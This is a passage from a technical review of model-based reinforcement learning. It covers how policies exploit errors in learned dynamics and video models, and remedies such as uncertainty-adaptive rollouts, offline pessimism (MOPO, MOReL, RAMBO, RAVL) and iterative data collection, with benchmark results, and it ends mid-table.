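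In BorderWorld, the three older kinds of update that Aminmansour and colleagues tested failed with an imperfect model, while this one did not. It also did well on three standard tasks, but that result is weaker evidence about hallucinated values because updating over several steps can speed up learning anyway. A predecessor model also depends on the policy, because when two states lead to the same next state, the one the agent visits more often is more likely to be the predecessor. The researchers avoided this problem by collecting the model's data with a fixed policy.

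MBPO predicts forward, so it remains exposed to hallucinated values even with short rollouts. When $k = 1$, every update on a predicted transition still moves a real state's value toward that of an imagined state. Offline reinforcement learning has a related *edge-of-reach* problem, which concerns states that rollouts reach only at their last step.

### Failures on a second benchmark

MBPO's best-known results come from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of test tasks. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) also tested MBPO on the DeepMind Control Suite, which has similar simulated bodies and uses the same physics engine. They set $k$ to 1 throughout, so errors could not compound over a rollout. With this setting, MBPO matched the original on six Gym tasks and learned faster than SAC. With the same settings, it never improved on a random policy in six of the fifteen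 DeepMind tasks, although SAC made progress on all six.

The learned models were much less accurate on these tasks. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil measured the size of the prediction error as a percentage of the size of the correct answer, which included the next state and the reward, so a model that always predicted zero would score 100 percent. The error settled well below 25 percent on the Gym tasks. It stayed above 25 percent on the failing DeepMind tasks, and above 100 percent on the two hopper tasks.

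Model error was only part of the explanation. When MBPO used the simulator itself instead of the learned model, it began to learn on tasks where it had failed completely, but on four of the six tasks in this test it still did not consistently learn faster than SAC.

Several of the failures don't look like model exploitation either. Rewards in the DeepMind suite lie between 0 and 1, so no true value can be negative, yet some value estimates fell to around −100 million and others collapsed to about zero. On those tasks the value function was too pessimistic, which gave the policy little useful signal to learn from. On the two tasks with a four-legged body, training on predicted data instead made the value function's overestimates larger. Periodically resetting the policy and value networks, but not the model, let MBPO outperform ordinary SAC on both tasks, so the failures there came at least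 partly from how those networks learned.

In a follow-up, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) traced the trouble to two details of how MBPO trains its networks. First, one network predicts both the state and the reward, and its training loss adds their errors together. If the numbers describing the state are much larger than the reward, the network can reduce its loss without learning the reward well. On a task where a humanoid must stand up, the model predicted rewards near zero even when the recorded rewards were clearly positive. Most of the agent's training data came from the model, so these near-zero rewards outweighed the real ones.

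The second is the common practice of predicting the change in state instead of the next state. On the humanoid task, this greatly increased the model's predicted variance, so its random predictions were less reliable.

Rescaling every output to a similar range got the humanoid policy above random performance for the first time, but it still did worse than SAC. When Barkley and Fridovich-Keil also had the network predict the next state directly, MBPO outperformed SAC on five of the seven failing tasks (the first paper counted six) and kept its strong results in Gym. The two exceptions were the hopper tasks. In the earlier test, MBPO did worse than SAC on the hopper even with a perfect model, so something other than prediction error is probably limiting its performance there.

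They also tested two later versions of MBPO that use uncertainty estimates to filter, penalize or reject predicted data. Both failed in the same way until they received the same two changes. An uncertainty filter is unlikely to reject a predicted reward of zero when the network's uncertainty about it is low.

### Adapting the length to the model's uncertainty

MBPO's schedule applies one rollout length to every starting state, although a model may be accurate for 50 steps from one state and wrong after two from another. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues, 2024) introduces MACURA, which ends a rollout when the ensemble members' predictions differ too much.

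The disagreement measure compares the bell curves that each pair of members predicts, so it reflects differences in both mean and spread. To set the limit, the program starts many rollouts from real states and measures the disagreement at the first step of each. It takes the value $\hat u$ that 95 percent of these measurements fall below, averages it over all $K$ rounds so far, and multiplies by a constant $\xi$:

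$$\kappa = \frac{\xi}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\hat u_j .$$

With $\xi = 1$, about one rollout in 20 stops immediately. The others continue until their disagreement passes $\kappa$ or they reach 10 steps. $\kappa$ starts high early in training, when rough predictions are good enough to learn a basic policy, and falls automatically as the model improves.

MACURA learned substantially faster than MBPO on the ant and the humanoid, and its final performance was often better than SAC's. Part of the gain came from exploration, since in the main comparison MACURA added random noise to its actions in the real environment and MBPO did not. Without that noise, MACURA did much worse on the humanoid.

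The constant $\xi$ still needs tuning for each task. On the humanoid, learning became unstable when $\xi$ was too high, which Frauenknecht and colleagues attribute to model exploitation. Learning also became unstable when $\xi$ was too low. They suspect that a low $\xi$ restricts the predicted data to a narrow range, and that the value function then overfits to it.

MACURA checks each step separately, so a rollout can accumulate many errors that are each just below the limit. This is why it also needs the 10-step cap. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) introduced Infoprop, which keeps a running total of the error.

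Infoprop first changes how the program draws the next state. Suppose there is only one state variable. Let $\bar\mu$ be the mean of the members' predictions, $\sigma^2$ their combined estimate of the randomness in the environment, and $\delta^2$ the variance of their means, which represents model error. If a randomly chosen member produces the value $\hat s$, Infoprop draws the next state from a normal distribution with

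$$\text{mean } \bar\mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\delta^2}(\hat s - \bar\mu), \qquad \text{variance } \frac{\sigma^2\delta^2}{\sigma^2+\delta^2}.$$

The mean has the same form as the shrinkage formula for the optimizer's curse. If the members agree exactly, $\delta^2$ is zero and the program uses $\hat s$ unchanged. The more they disagree, the more it pulls $\hat s$ toward their shared mean. Over many draws, the next states vary only as much as the environment itself is estimated to.

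The variance in this formula also measures how much uncertainty remains, given $\hat s$, about what the real environment would have done. Infoprop converts this variance into bits of lost information. It stops the rollout if a single step loses more information than 99 percent of the steps in the recorded data, or if the total loss exceeds 100 times the 1st percentile of per-step losses in that data. If that percentile is 0.02 bits, the limit is 2 bits, which allows 100 steps at 0.02 bits each but only 10 steps at 0.2.

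On the hopper, Infoprop produced rollouts of up to 100 steps, compared with 11 for MBPO and at most 10 for MACURA. Its predicted data also matched the real data more closely in the one state variable that Frauenknecht and colleagues plot. Policies trained with Infoprop did at least as well as MACURA's on several tasks.

The method assumes that the members' shared mean has no significant bias wherever it allows rollouts. An error that all the members share violates this assumption without increasing their disagreement. Neither MACURA nor Infoprop would stop a rollout because of such an error, and Infoprop could continue the rollout for 100 steps. Infoprop also removes some of the variation between members that seems to have made ME-TRPO hard to exploit. When the environment is almost deterministic, $\sigma^2$ is close to zero and the next state is nearly always the shared mean. Policies overfitted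 to this kind of prediction in the ME-TRPO tests.

Infoprop's rollouts were not longer on every task. On the ant, they became shorter during training, which Frauenknecht and colleagues link to the model overfitting its earliest data. On the humanoid, learning was unstable even though the model produced high-quality data. The researchers think the most likely cause is that the value function overfits and gradually loses its ability to learn from new data.

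## Penalties for leaving the data

MACURA and Infoprop can tolerate some wrong predictions because the agent keeps acting in the real environment, where its failed attempts become new training data. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent doesn't act in the real environment until deployment, so no real failure can expose a wrong prediction during training.

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, first trained policies without any safeguard in models learned from fixed datasets. On the hopper, half-cheetah and walker, the real return could fall quickly after a few hundred policy updates, seemingly because prolonged optimization exploited the models' errors. The researchers saw the decline only because they tested the policies in the physics simulator, which an offline learner can't do. The models were still useful, since policies trained in them were often as good as those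 from the best model-free offline methods of the time.

Most remedies are *pessimistic*, which means that they treat an outcome the data can't confirm as worse than the model predicts.

### MOPO: subtracting uncertainty from the reward

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, keep MBPO's short rollouts but train the policy on a reduced reward,

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a),$$

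where $u(s,a)$ estimates the model's error and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a hopper can make a short hop, which is common in the recordings, or a long leap, which is rare. For simplicity, let the run end after one step and $\lambda = 2$.

| Action | Predicted reward | Estimated uncertainty | Penalized reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short hop | 5 | 0.1 | 4.8 |
| Long leap | 8 | 2 | 4 |

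The penalty makes the policy choose the hop instead of the leap. The choice changes when $\lambda$ is about 1.6, so $\lambda = 1$ would be too weak to change it. If the leap really ends in a fall and earns 1, the penalty gains the agent 4 points, but if the prediction of 8 was right, the agent loses 3.

The theory behind the penalty starts from an exact formula for the gap between the two returns. At each step of a rollout, the model's error matters only to the extent that the predicted next state is better or worse than the real one. Let $V$ be the real return that the policy would earn from a given state onward, and let

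$$G(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \text{model}}[V(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \text{real}}[V(s')].$$

A policy's return in the model minus its real return equals $\gamma$ times the expected discounted sum of $G$ along its rollouts in the model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$, so $G$ is at most the total variation distance between the model's and the real next-state distributions, divided by $1-\gamma$. If $u$ is always at least that distance, setting $\lambda = \gamma/(1-\gamma)$ makes the penalized return a lower bound on the real return.

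Let $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ be the expected discounted sum of $u$ along the model rollouts of policy $\pi$. Yu and colleagues prove that the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest penalized return satisfies

$$\eta(\hat\pi) \ge \eta(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi.$$

The factor of 2 arises because the model may underestimate the value of $\pi$ by up to $\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$, and the penalty subtracts the same amount again. The model should be fairly accurate for the policy that collected the data, so $\hat\pi$ should be at least nearly as good as that policy.

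With $\gamma = 0.99$, the theoretical $\lambda$ is 99, so an error bound of 0.01 would cancel almost a full step's reward. In practice, Yu and colleagues choose $\lambda$ by hand. They also have no reliable upper bound on the error. Each network in their ensemble predicts a bell curve, and they use the largest predicted standard deviation as $u$, which they acknowledge has no theoretical guarantee. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* says MOPO-style methods typically measure uncertainty by the disagreement between ensemble members, but the original MOPO penalizes the predicted standard deviation, which can include aleatoric uncertainty.

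The main test was D4RL, a benchmark of recorded datasets for offline learning, where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert scores 100. On 12 datasets for the half-cheetah, hopper and walker, MOPO averaged 36.7 and plain MBPO averaged 23.5. MOPO scored higher on all except a hopper dataset that included an expert's runs. On that dataset, MOPO scored 23.7, MBPO scored 56.0, and simple imitation of the recorded actions scored 111.9.

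MOPO did much better when the task differed from the recorded one. Yu and colleagues took recordings of a half-cheetah learning to run and changed the reward so that it also had to jump. MOPO's policy scored 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best recorded run and 2,971 for MBPO. The penalty let the policy leave the data where the extra reward outweighed it.

*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) later combined MOPO's penalty with PPO to train policies for physical robots from fixed datasets.

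### MOReL: ending the run in unknown territory

Kidambi and colleagues classify each state-action pair as known or unknown. In their practical version, a pair is unknown if the predictions of any two of four networks differ by more than a threshold. Unknown pairs lead to an extra state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and where it receives a reward of $-\kappa$ at every step. For known pairs, the model and the reward are unchanged.

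In the hopper example, a disagreement above the threshold would rule out the leap even if the model predicted a reward of 80. MOPO would still accept the leap because that reward would outweigh the penalty. Yu and colleagues suggest that a soft penalty helps by letting a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states.

MOReL's guarantee has two parts. Suppose rewards lie between $-1$ and 1, $\kappa = 1$, the starting states are known, and the model's total variation error is at most $\alpha$ wherever the detector reports "known". A policy's return in the pessimistic model then exceeds its real return by at most

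$$\frac{2\gamma\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, this is 198, on a scale that runs only from $-100$ to 100. With $\alpha = 0.0001$, it is about 2. As with the simulation lemma, the guarantee is useful only for a very accurate model.

The second part concerns what pessimism costs. Even with unlimited data from the same source, the learned policy can fall short of the best one by up to

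$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{T}\right],$$

where $T$ is the step at which the best policy first enters unknown territory. If that happens at step 500, the possible loss is 1.3. If it happens at step 10, the possible loss is 181.

On D4RL, MOReL averaged 64.4 across the 12 datasets. Its advantage over MOPO's published scores came entirely from the hopper and walker, since MOPO did better on all four half-cheetah datasets. Kidambi and colleagues plotted the return in the pessimistic model against the real return throughout training. The two rose together, and the model return never substantially exceeded the real one, so there was no sign of model exploitation.

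### RAMBO: a model trained to disappoint the policy

MOPO and MOReL both need to know where the model is unreliable, and ensemble disagreement can be a poor guide to that. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, avoid estimating uncertainty. They look for the policy with the best return in the worst model that is still consistent with the data:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\hat T \in \mathcal{M}}\ \hat\eta(\pi; \hat T).$$

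The set $\mathcal{M}$ contains every model whose predictions on the recorded states and actions are close to those of the best-fitting model. The models in the set can predict anything for other states and actions.

RAMBO first fits an ensemble to the data in the usual way. It then alternates between two kinds of update. One improves the policy with short rollouts in the current model, and the other changes the model to reduce

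$$w\,\hat\eta(\pi;\hat T) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\left[\log \hat T(s', r \mid s,a)\right].$$

The first term trains the model to lower the policy's return, and the second keeps the model accurate on the recordings. Because the first term has a small weight $w$ (0.0003 in the experiments), the second dominates where there are data, and the first lowers the return mainly where data are scarce. For example, the model could learn to predict that a long leap ends in a fall, because few recorded leaps contradict that prediction.

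If the true dynamics belong to $\mathcal{M}$, the return in the worst model is a lower bound on the real return. An earlier theoretical result limits how far the chosen policy can fall short of any comparison policy that the data cover. The limit grows with the square root of a coverage measure, which is at most the largest ratio of how often the comparison policy visits a state-action pair to how often that pair appears in the dataset. Both results assume an exact solution to the max-min problem, but RAMBO approximates one by alternating gradient steps.

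RAMBO averaged 68.9 on the 12 D4RL datasets, and 57.9 when Rigter and colleagues turned off the adversarial updates. It did much worse on six tasks in which a four-legged robot must navigate a maze, averaging 11 points, compared with 63 for the best model-free method. MOPO and MOReL scored zero in every maze. A possible reason, mentioned by Rigter and colleagues, is that model-based policies are too aggressive and run into walls.

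These scores don't establish which form of pessimism is best, because the published figures for MOPO alone differ by more than the methods differ from each other. Rigter and colleagues list an average of about 34 for MOPO. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) lists about 70 for MOPO and 68 for RAMBO on the same version of the datasets.

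### Keeping the policy close to recorded behavior

Another approach restricts the policy instead of changing the reward or the model. A *behavioral prior* is a policy trained to imitate the recorded actions, and training penalizes the new policy for departing from it. The usual measure of this departure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which language-model training also uses for this purpose.

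Suppose there are two actions, and the new policy chooses one of them 90 percent of the time. The divergence is 0.8 if the prior chose that action 30 percent of the time, and 3.8 if the prior chose it 1 percent of the time. The penalty is therefore large when the new policy favors actions the prior rarely chose, whatever the model predicts about them.

A behavioral prior doesn't require an uncertainty estimate, so it can protect against errors that all members of an ensemble share. But it also discourages unusual actions whose outcomes the model predicts well. Kidambi and colleagues say this kind of restriction may be too conservative. The protection is also incomplete, because a series of small departures from the usual actions can still lead to an unfamiliar state.

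Dreamer 4, the Minecraft agent in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, uses a behavioral prior. Its data are 2,541 hours of recorded human play. The agent first learns to predict the video, then to imitate the players and predict rewards, and finally improves its policy on rollouts in the model. For the last phase, the program keeps a frozen copy of the imitation policy as $\pi_{\text{prior}}$ and minimizes

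$$\frac{1-\alpha}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-}\ln\pi(a \mid s) - \frac{\alpha}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\ln\pi(a \mid s) + \frac{\beta}{N}\sum \mathrm{KL}\left[\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{prior}}\right].$$

$D^+$ contains the imagined steps that turned out at least as well as the value function predicted, and $D^-$ contains the rest. $N$ is the total number of steps, $\alpha = 0.5$, and $\beta = 0.3$. The first two terms make good actions more likely and bad ones less likely, and the third pulls the policy toward the players' behavior.

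The loss uses only the sign of each surprise. The stated purpose is to give all tasks equal weight, but this probably also limits exploitation, since an absurdly high predicted return counts no more than a slightly favorable one. Half of the model's training mixture consists of sequences in which a player completes one of the tasks. As another precaution, the program excludes these sequences from the video-prediction loss so that the model doesn't become too optimistic.

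In 1,000 hour-long games, Dreamer 4 obtained an iron pickaxe in 29 percent and a diamond in 0.7 percent, or about seven games. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds after learning only from offline data. An imitation agent built on a large vision-language model made the pickaxe in 11 percent of games. Training inside its world model also improved on Dreamer 4's own imitation policy, with larger gains on harder items. Because that comparison removes the whole last training phase, it doesn't show how much the prior alone contributed. The world model still makes errors that a policy might exploit, such as inventory items that change over time.

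### HaWMPO: discounting unreliable video

In *HaWMPO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) penalize robot policies trained in generated video. They train a separate network to score the unreliability of each eight-frame clip from 0 to 1. To create its training data, they use the video model to predict the results of recorded actions, then compare the predicted clips with the real footage. The target score gives equal weight to visual features, depth, motion and image quality.

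During policy training, the reward $R$ for a clip with score $H$ becomes

$$\hat R = (1 - \alpha H)R .$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$, even the least reliable clip keeps 70 percent of its reward.

HaWMPO can then undo this reduction when it weights each attempt relative to its group, as WMPO does. If one of eight attempts is a false success and the other seven receive zero reward, the false success gets a weight of 2.47 whether its reward is 1 or 0.7, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the scaling. The penalty makes a difference when the group also contains a genuine success. If the genuine success keeps its reward of 1 and the false one is reduced to 0.7, their weights are 1.96 and 1.21, instead of 1.62 each. So the method favors reliable successes over unreliable ones, but may offer little protection where the policy otherwise always fails.

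The scoring network did well in a small test on 50 clips, 18 of which people had labeled as hallucinated. Given one clip of each kind, the network would score the hallucinated one higher about 94 percent of the time. A standard measure of image quality would do so only 31 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing.

On three groups of tasks from LIBERO, a simulated robot-arm benchmark, HaWMPO raised average success from the starting policy's 48.7 percent to 63.7 percent. The strongest alternative, a version of WoVR that does not update the video model along with the policy, reached 60.9 percent. HaWMPO did worse than that version on one group, with 61.6 percent against 64.0, but a stronger penalty ($\alpha = 1$) raised its result there to 66.2 percent. Chen and colleagues write in one place that they chose $\alpha$ for each group and in another that they kept it at 0.3. The 61.6 percent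 result matches the fixed setting.

On a physical robot, HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 27 for the starting policy and 29 for WoVR. Differences this small could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their hand-designed measures may miss some kinds of hallucination, that the tasks were mostly short, and that the scoring network doesn't adapt during policy training.

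### The edge-of-reach problem

Offline training can fail even with a perfect model. Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true dynamics, left everything else unchanged, and found that performance collapsed on most of the datasets. If model error were the cause, this change should have fixed the failure. Uncertainty penalties are zero under the true dynamics, so in this test all methods that rely on them reduce to MBPO on a fixed dataset.

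Sims and colleagues trace the collapse to the short rollouts. Suppose the recordings cover positions 0 to 10 on a track, the agent moves at most one unit per step, and rollouts last five steps. The agent can reach position 14.5 only on the last step, whatever policy it follows. Sims and colleagues call such a state *edge-of-reach*. It appears in the training data as the result of an action but never as the start of one.

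The value function's training target for a step that ends at 14.5 uses the estimated value at 14.5, but no training example corrects that estimate. If it is too high, the policy learns to head for 14.5. The rollout always stops there, so the agent gets no data showing that nothing good follows. The inflated value then spreads to the states that lead there, and the estimates can grow without limit.

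This resembles the hallucinated values that Aminmansour and colleagues described, but edge-of-reach states can be real, and the model can predict them correctly.

Sims and colleagues reproduced the failure using the true dynamics of a point moving on a plane. The final policy moved the point toward an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of the reward. Training succeeded when they supplied the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which made up just 0.4 percent of the states sampled.

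On the D4RL walker, they also checked whether false rewards from the learned model could explain the exploding values. That would have required predicted rewards of around 100 million, but the predicted rewards stayed below 10 and were no larger than the true ones.

Their remedy, Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL), applies pessimism to the value function instead of the model. It trains several value functions and uses the lowest in each target:

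$$r + \gamma \min_i Q_i(s', a').$$

The value functions' estimates differ most at states they were never trained on, so the minimum estimate is low there. The table compares RAVL with MOBILE, a leading method that penalizes model uncertainty. Each figure is the average D4RL score over three datasets.

| Body | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
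|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 85 | 76 | 85 | 88 |
| Hopper | 108 | 32 | 101 | 103 |
| Walker | 98 | 8 | 95 | 97 |

Sims and colleagues write that existing methods "completely fail" with the true dynamics, which is true for the walker but not for the half-cheetah. Still, RAVL comes close to MOBILE without any penalty for model uncertainty. Sims and colleagues suggest that the older penalties worked largely by accident. Model uncertainty tends to be higher far from the data, where edge-of-reach states are also more likely to lie, so penalizing uncertainty also discourages the policy from visiting those states.

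### What model error still explains

The D4RL result weakens the common inference that if an uncertainty penalty improves a policy's score, the policy had been exploiting the model. The penalty may instead have been correcting the value function. This could explain the gains of MOPO and RAMBO over unpenalized training, since both learn values from short rollouts.

This doubt doesn't apply to every case. Ha and Schmidhuber's agent had no value function, and its rollouts lasted until it died or time ran out, so edge-of-reach states can't account for the missing fireballs. Kurutach and colleagues also used full-length rollouts when they saw exploitation on the swimmer. Kidambi and colleagues saw their decline with a policy-gradient method rather than MBPO, so the test with true dynamics doesn't directly explain it either.

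Sims and colleagues also note that the dynamics models for the main offline benchmarks are highly accurate, so the value problem is the larger one there. They treat model error as a separate problem and suggest combining RAVL with an uncertainty penalty where that error is significant. It is probably significant in generated robot video, given errors such as the square piece that failed to jam.

### The cost of refusing unfamiliar actions

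Every form of pessimism rejects some actions that would have worked. Kidambi and colleagues point out that their detector may mark a state as unknown even where the model is accurate, because the detector tests whether the data can guarantee accuracy. The hopper then never makes the leap, even if it would have worked.

Part of this loss in performance is unavoidable. Kidambi and colleagues prove that in some environments, any policy learned only from the dataset must fall short of the best one, by nearly as much as the upper limit on MOReL's shortfall. If the dataset never shows what follows a certain action, two environments that differ only there produce the same data, and no method can determine which one produced it.

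The loss depends heavily on how the data was collected. MOReL's ant scored 3,663 with data from a partly trained policy, but only 1,001 with the same amount of data from random actions.

The effect of a penalty also depends on its strength, which is hard to set without real trials. Rigter and colleagues ran RAMBO with three settings on each dataset and reported the one that did best in the real environment. One of the three turned the adversary off completely, and it did best on some datasets. When they instead chose the setting offline, from the size and stability of the value estimates, the average score fell from 68.9 to 65.5.

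## Correcting the model with new data

Penalties steer a policy away from the model's errors but don't correct them. If the agent can return to the real environment, its failed attempts there provide the data needed to correct the model. When a planner exploits an error, Ibarz and colleagues collect more real data and retrain the model, which they list among the remedies that have worked on their own robots.

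### Why optimistic errors get corrected and pessimistic ones last

Suppose a warehouse robot can choose among four routes, and its model predicts how many deliveries per hour it would make on each. So far the robot has driven only along the main aisle. In each round it takes the route with the highest prediction, and retraining then corrects the prediction for that route.

| Route | Real deliveries per hour | Prediction in round 1 | Prediction in round 2 | Prediction after round 2 |
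|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main aisle | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ramp | 2 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Side aisle | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Back corridor | 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In round 1 the robot takes the ramp, where its wheels slip, and makes two deliveries per hour instead of the predicted nine. In round 2 it takes the side aisle and makes six instead of seven. After that, the prediction for the side aisle is accurate and still the highest, so the robot keeps using it.

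The gap between predicted and real performance has fallen from 7 to 1 and then to 0, so the robot is no longer exploiting the model. But the back corridor would have allowed 8 deliveries per hour. Because the model predicts 3, the robot avoids the corridor and never collects the data that would raise the prediction. Comparing predicted and real returns can't reveal this kind of error, because the two agree for the policy the robot follows.

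A pessimistic error can disappear by chance, for instance if the robot sometimes picks a route at random. R-max, a classic algorithm for small environments, removes such errors deliberately by assuming the highest possible reward wherever it has too little data, the opposite of MOReL's HALT state. A robot using R-max would try every unfamiliar route, including the ramp.

Two rounds were enough to correct the optimistic errors when there were only four routes. A policy for a simulated body can vary in far more ways, which helps explain why Kurutach and colleagues' swimmer policy kept exploiting errors round after round.

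### Training on the states that new policies visit

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a theoretical reason for collecting data with each new policy. They begin with a batch method, which collects all its data beforehand, fits one model and finds the best policy in it. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of a policy, so that lower is better. Leaving aside any error in finding the best policy, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

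$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi') + \frac{c(\hat\pi) + c(\pi')}{2}\, H\, \epsilon \quad \text{for every policy } \pi'.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the model's average error on the kind of data it was trained on, and $H$ is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the range of possible costs. The mismatch $c(\pi)$ is the largest ratio of how often a policy visits a state-action pair to how often that pair appears in the data. A policy that spends 10 percent of its time in a situation that makes up 0.1 percent of the data has a mismatch of at least 100.

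No method can avoid $c(\pi')$, because an agent can't reliably match a good policy if its data rarely show what that policy does. The other term, $c(\hat\pi)$, is specific to the batch method. Nobody knows its value in advance, and optimization tends to raise it by drawing the policy to poorly sampled states.

Ross and Bagnell's alternative adapts DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), an earlier method for imitation learning. In each round, half of the new transitions come from running the current policy and half from a fixed exploration source, such as an expert's demonstrations. The program adds them to all the earlier data, refits the model and finds a new policy. The bound then becomes

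$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi') + c(\pi')\, H\, \bar\epsilon,$$

where $\hat\pi$ is now the best policy from any round, and $\bar\epsilon$ is the average over all rounds of each model's error on the data collected in its own round. The term $c(\hat\pi)$ has disappeared because half of those data come from the policy that the model produced.

Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, costs lie between 0 and 1, both error terms are 0.001, the comparison policy's mismatch is 2 and the learned policy's is 100. The batch method's policy could then have a total cost up to 4.6 higher than the comparison policy's, where the highest possible total is 10. With the iterative method, the difference is at most 0.18.

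$\bar\epsilon$ may not be small, since each model has to predict data that its own policy has yet to collect. Ross and Bagnell therefore require a *no-regret* fitting method, whose average error over many rounds approaches that of the single best model for all the pooled data. They prove that, with such a method, either the process finds a policy nearly as good as any that the exploration data cover well, or no model of the chosen type fits the pooled data. The researcher can recognize the second case by its high training error and switch to a more flexible model. With a batch method, the researcher can't rely on this check, because training error can be low even when the policy fails.

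The exploration data also help with pessimistic errors. The guarantee would cover the back corridor only if those data included it. Ross and Bagnell insist on an even split because, if exploration data were only a small share of the training data, a model with limited flexibility might fit them poorly in order to fit the rest better.

They tested this on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls, averaging results over 20 repetitions. For hovering, they fitted linear models to 100 new transitions per round. The iterative method outperformed the batch method with all three exploration sources they tried, and eventually outperformed the expert controller. Only one of the three sources let the batch method hover well. An earlier iterative method, which used expert data only in the first round, improved at first and then plateaued.

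### Looking for states where models disagree

Ross and Bagnell assume that someone can supply good exploration data. In *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020), an agent called Plan2Explore finds such data itself. It treats disagreement between models as a reward, whereas MOPO-style methods subtract it as a penalty.

The agent first trains a world model on the camera images recorded so far. It also trains five small networks to predict features of the next image from the model's current state and an action. An exploration policy then learns entirely inside the world model, and its only reward is the variance of the five predictions. Finally, the agent runs this policy in the real environment, adds the results to the data and repeats the process. The reward for returning to a region shrinks as the networks train on data from that region.

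Rewarding prediction error instead would keep drawing the agent to random events, which it can never predict. The five networks learn to predict the average outcome, so with enough data they agree even about random events. Planning inside the model also lets the agent estimate how novel a state is before reaching it, whereas many earlier methods computed this only afterwards, when the state was no longer new. A version of Plan2Explore that could plan only one step beyond the recorded states performed worse.

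Sekar and colleagues tested the agent on 20 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with three training runs for each setting. The agent first explored without any task reward. They then supplied a reward function and trained a policy in the finished model, with no further real data. The resulting policies performed nearly as well as those of Dreamer, a similar agent that had received the task reward all along.

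Another cheetah experiment reused the model that Dreamer had built while learning to run forward. Policies trained in it for running backward or flipping over did about as well as those trained on data from random exploration. Dreamer's data came from policies that were trying to run forward, so its model had little basis for predicting other movements. Plan2Explore's model worked for all four movements.

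Plan2Explore would send the warehouse robot down the back corridor, because the predicted number of deliveries doesn't affect its reward. It would also send the robot onto the ramp and toward any other unfamiliar hazard. Seeking out hazards did no harm in these experiments, which were all run in simulation. The method can miss an error that all five networks share.

### Updating video models of robots

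Retraining a large video model after every small policy change would take too much computation and too many robot trials. Two projects from 2026 update the model only once or twice.

*WoVR* updates its video model with new data once. Its main tests use four groups of ten LIBERO tasks, with a physics simulator in place of the real world. For each group, the starting policy makes 1,500 attempts, which are used to train the video model. The policy then improves inside that model and makes another 1,000 attempts in the simulator. *WoVR* refines the video model on these new attempts, then continues training the policy inside it.

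This raised average success from 40.5 to 69.5 percent for a policy that started with very little training on demonstrations. Training directly in the simulator with the same budget of 2,500 attempts reached only 44.6 percent. A policy that started out well trained improved from 88.1 to about 96 percent.

A comparison on two of the four groups separates the amount of data from its source.

| Data used to train the video model | Average success of the final policy |
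|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 50.0% |
| 1,500 attempts by the starting policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 attempts by the starting policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 by the starting policy and 1,000 by the improved policy | 82.5% |

Another 1,000 attempts by the starting policy added less than 2 points, while 1,000 by the improved policy added almost 7. Ross and Bagnell's theory would predict this difference, although the paper gives only averages, without the spread across training runs. But most of the improvement came from training in the first model, before any update.

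*WoVR* also plots success in the video model against success in the simulator during training, which the two 2025 papers on training in generated video do not do. Before the update, success in the video model could keep rising while success in the simulator lagged behind. The two curves were closer together after the update.

*WoVR* also reports gains on two physical robots, from 51 to 80 percent on one and from 16 to 29 percent on the other. The researchers skipped the update in these robot experiments to save time, so the gains don't show whether the update helps. They instead trained the video model on attempts by several saved versions of the starting policy, which gave more varied data.

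In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) updated their model with data from a physical robot arm. The arm performed five kinds of task: stacking blocks, opening a book, erasing marks from a whiteboard, scooping snacks into a bowl and drawing a circle. The starting policy had learned from 25 demonstrations of each kind.

In each of two rounds, the robot made 50 real attempts at each kind of task, for a total of 500. Guo and colleagues used these to update a pretrained video model, mixing in its original training data to avoid overfitting to the new attempts. They then generated 500 imagined attempts per task and used a second network to pick out the ones that looked successful. Finally, they trained the policy to imitate the successful attempts, real and imagined.

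The success rate rose 39.2 percentage points above the starting policy's. Guo and colleagues attribute 11.6 of those points to the imagined attempts, so imitating the robot's real successes apparently accounts for most of the rest. On circle drawing, the hardest task, the policy did worse when the researchers halved the number of imagined attempts or left out the real ones.

They also checked which kinds of error the new data corrected. They replayed the recorded actions from 50 short clips in the video model and compared the predicted outcomes with the real ones.

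| Training data for the video model | Real failures predicted as successes | Real successes predicted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations | 11 of 20 | 2 of 30 |
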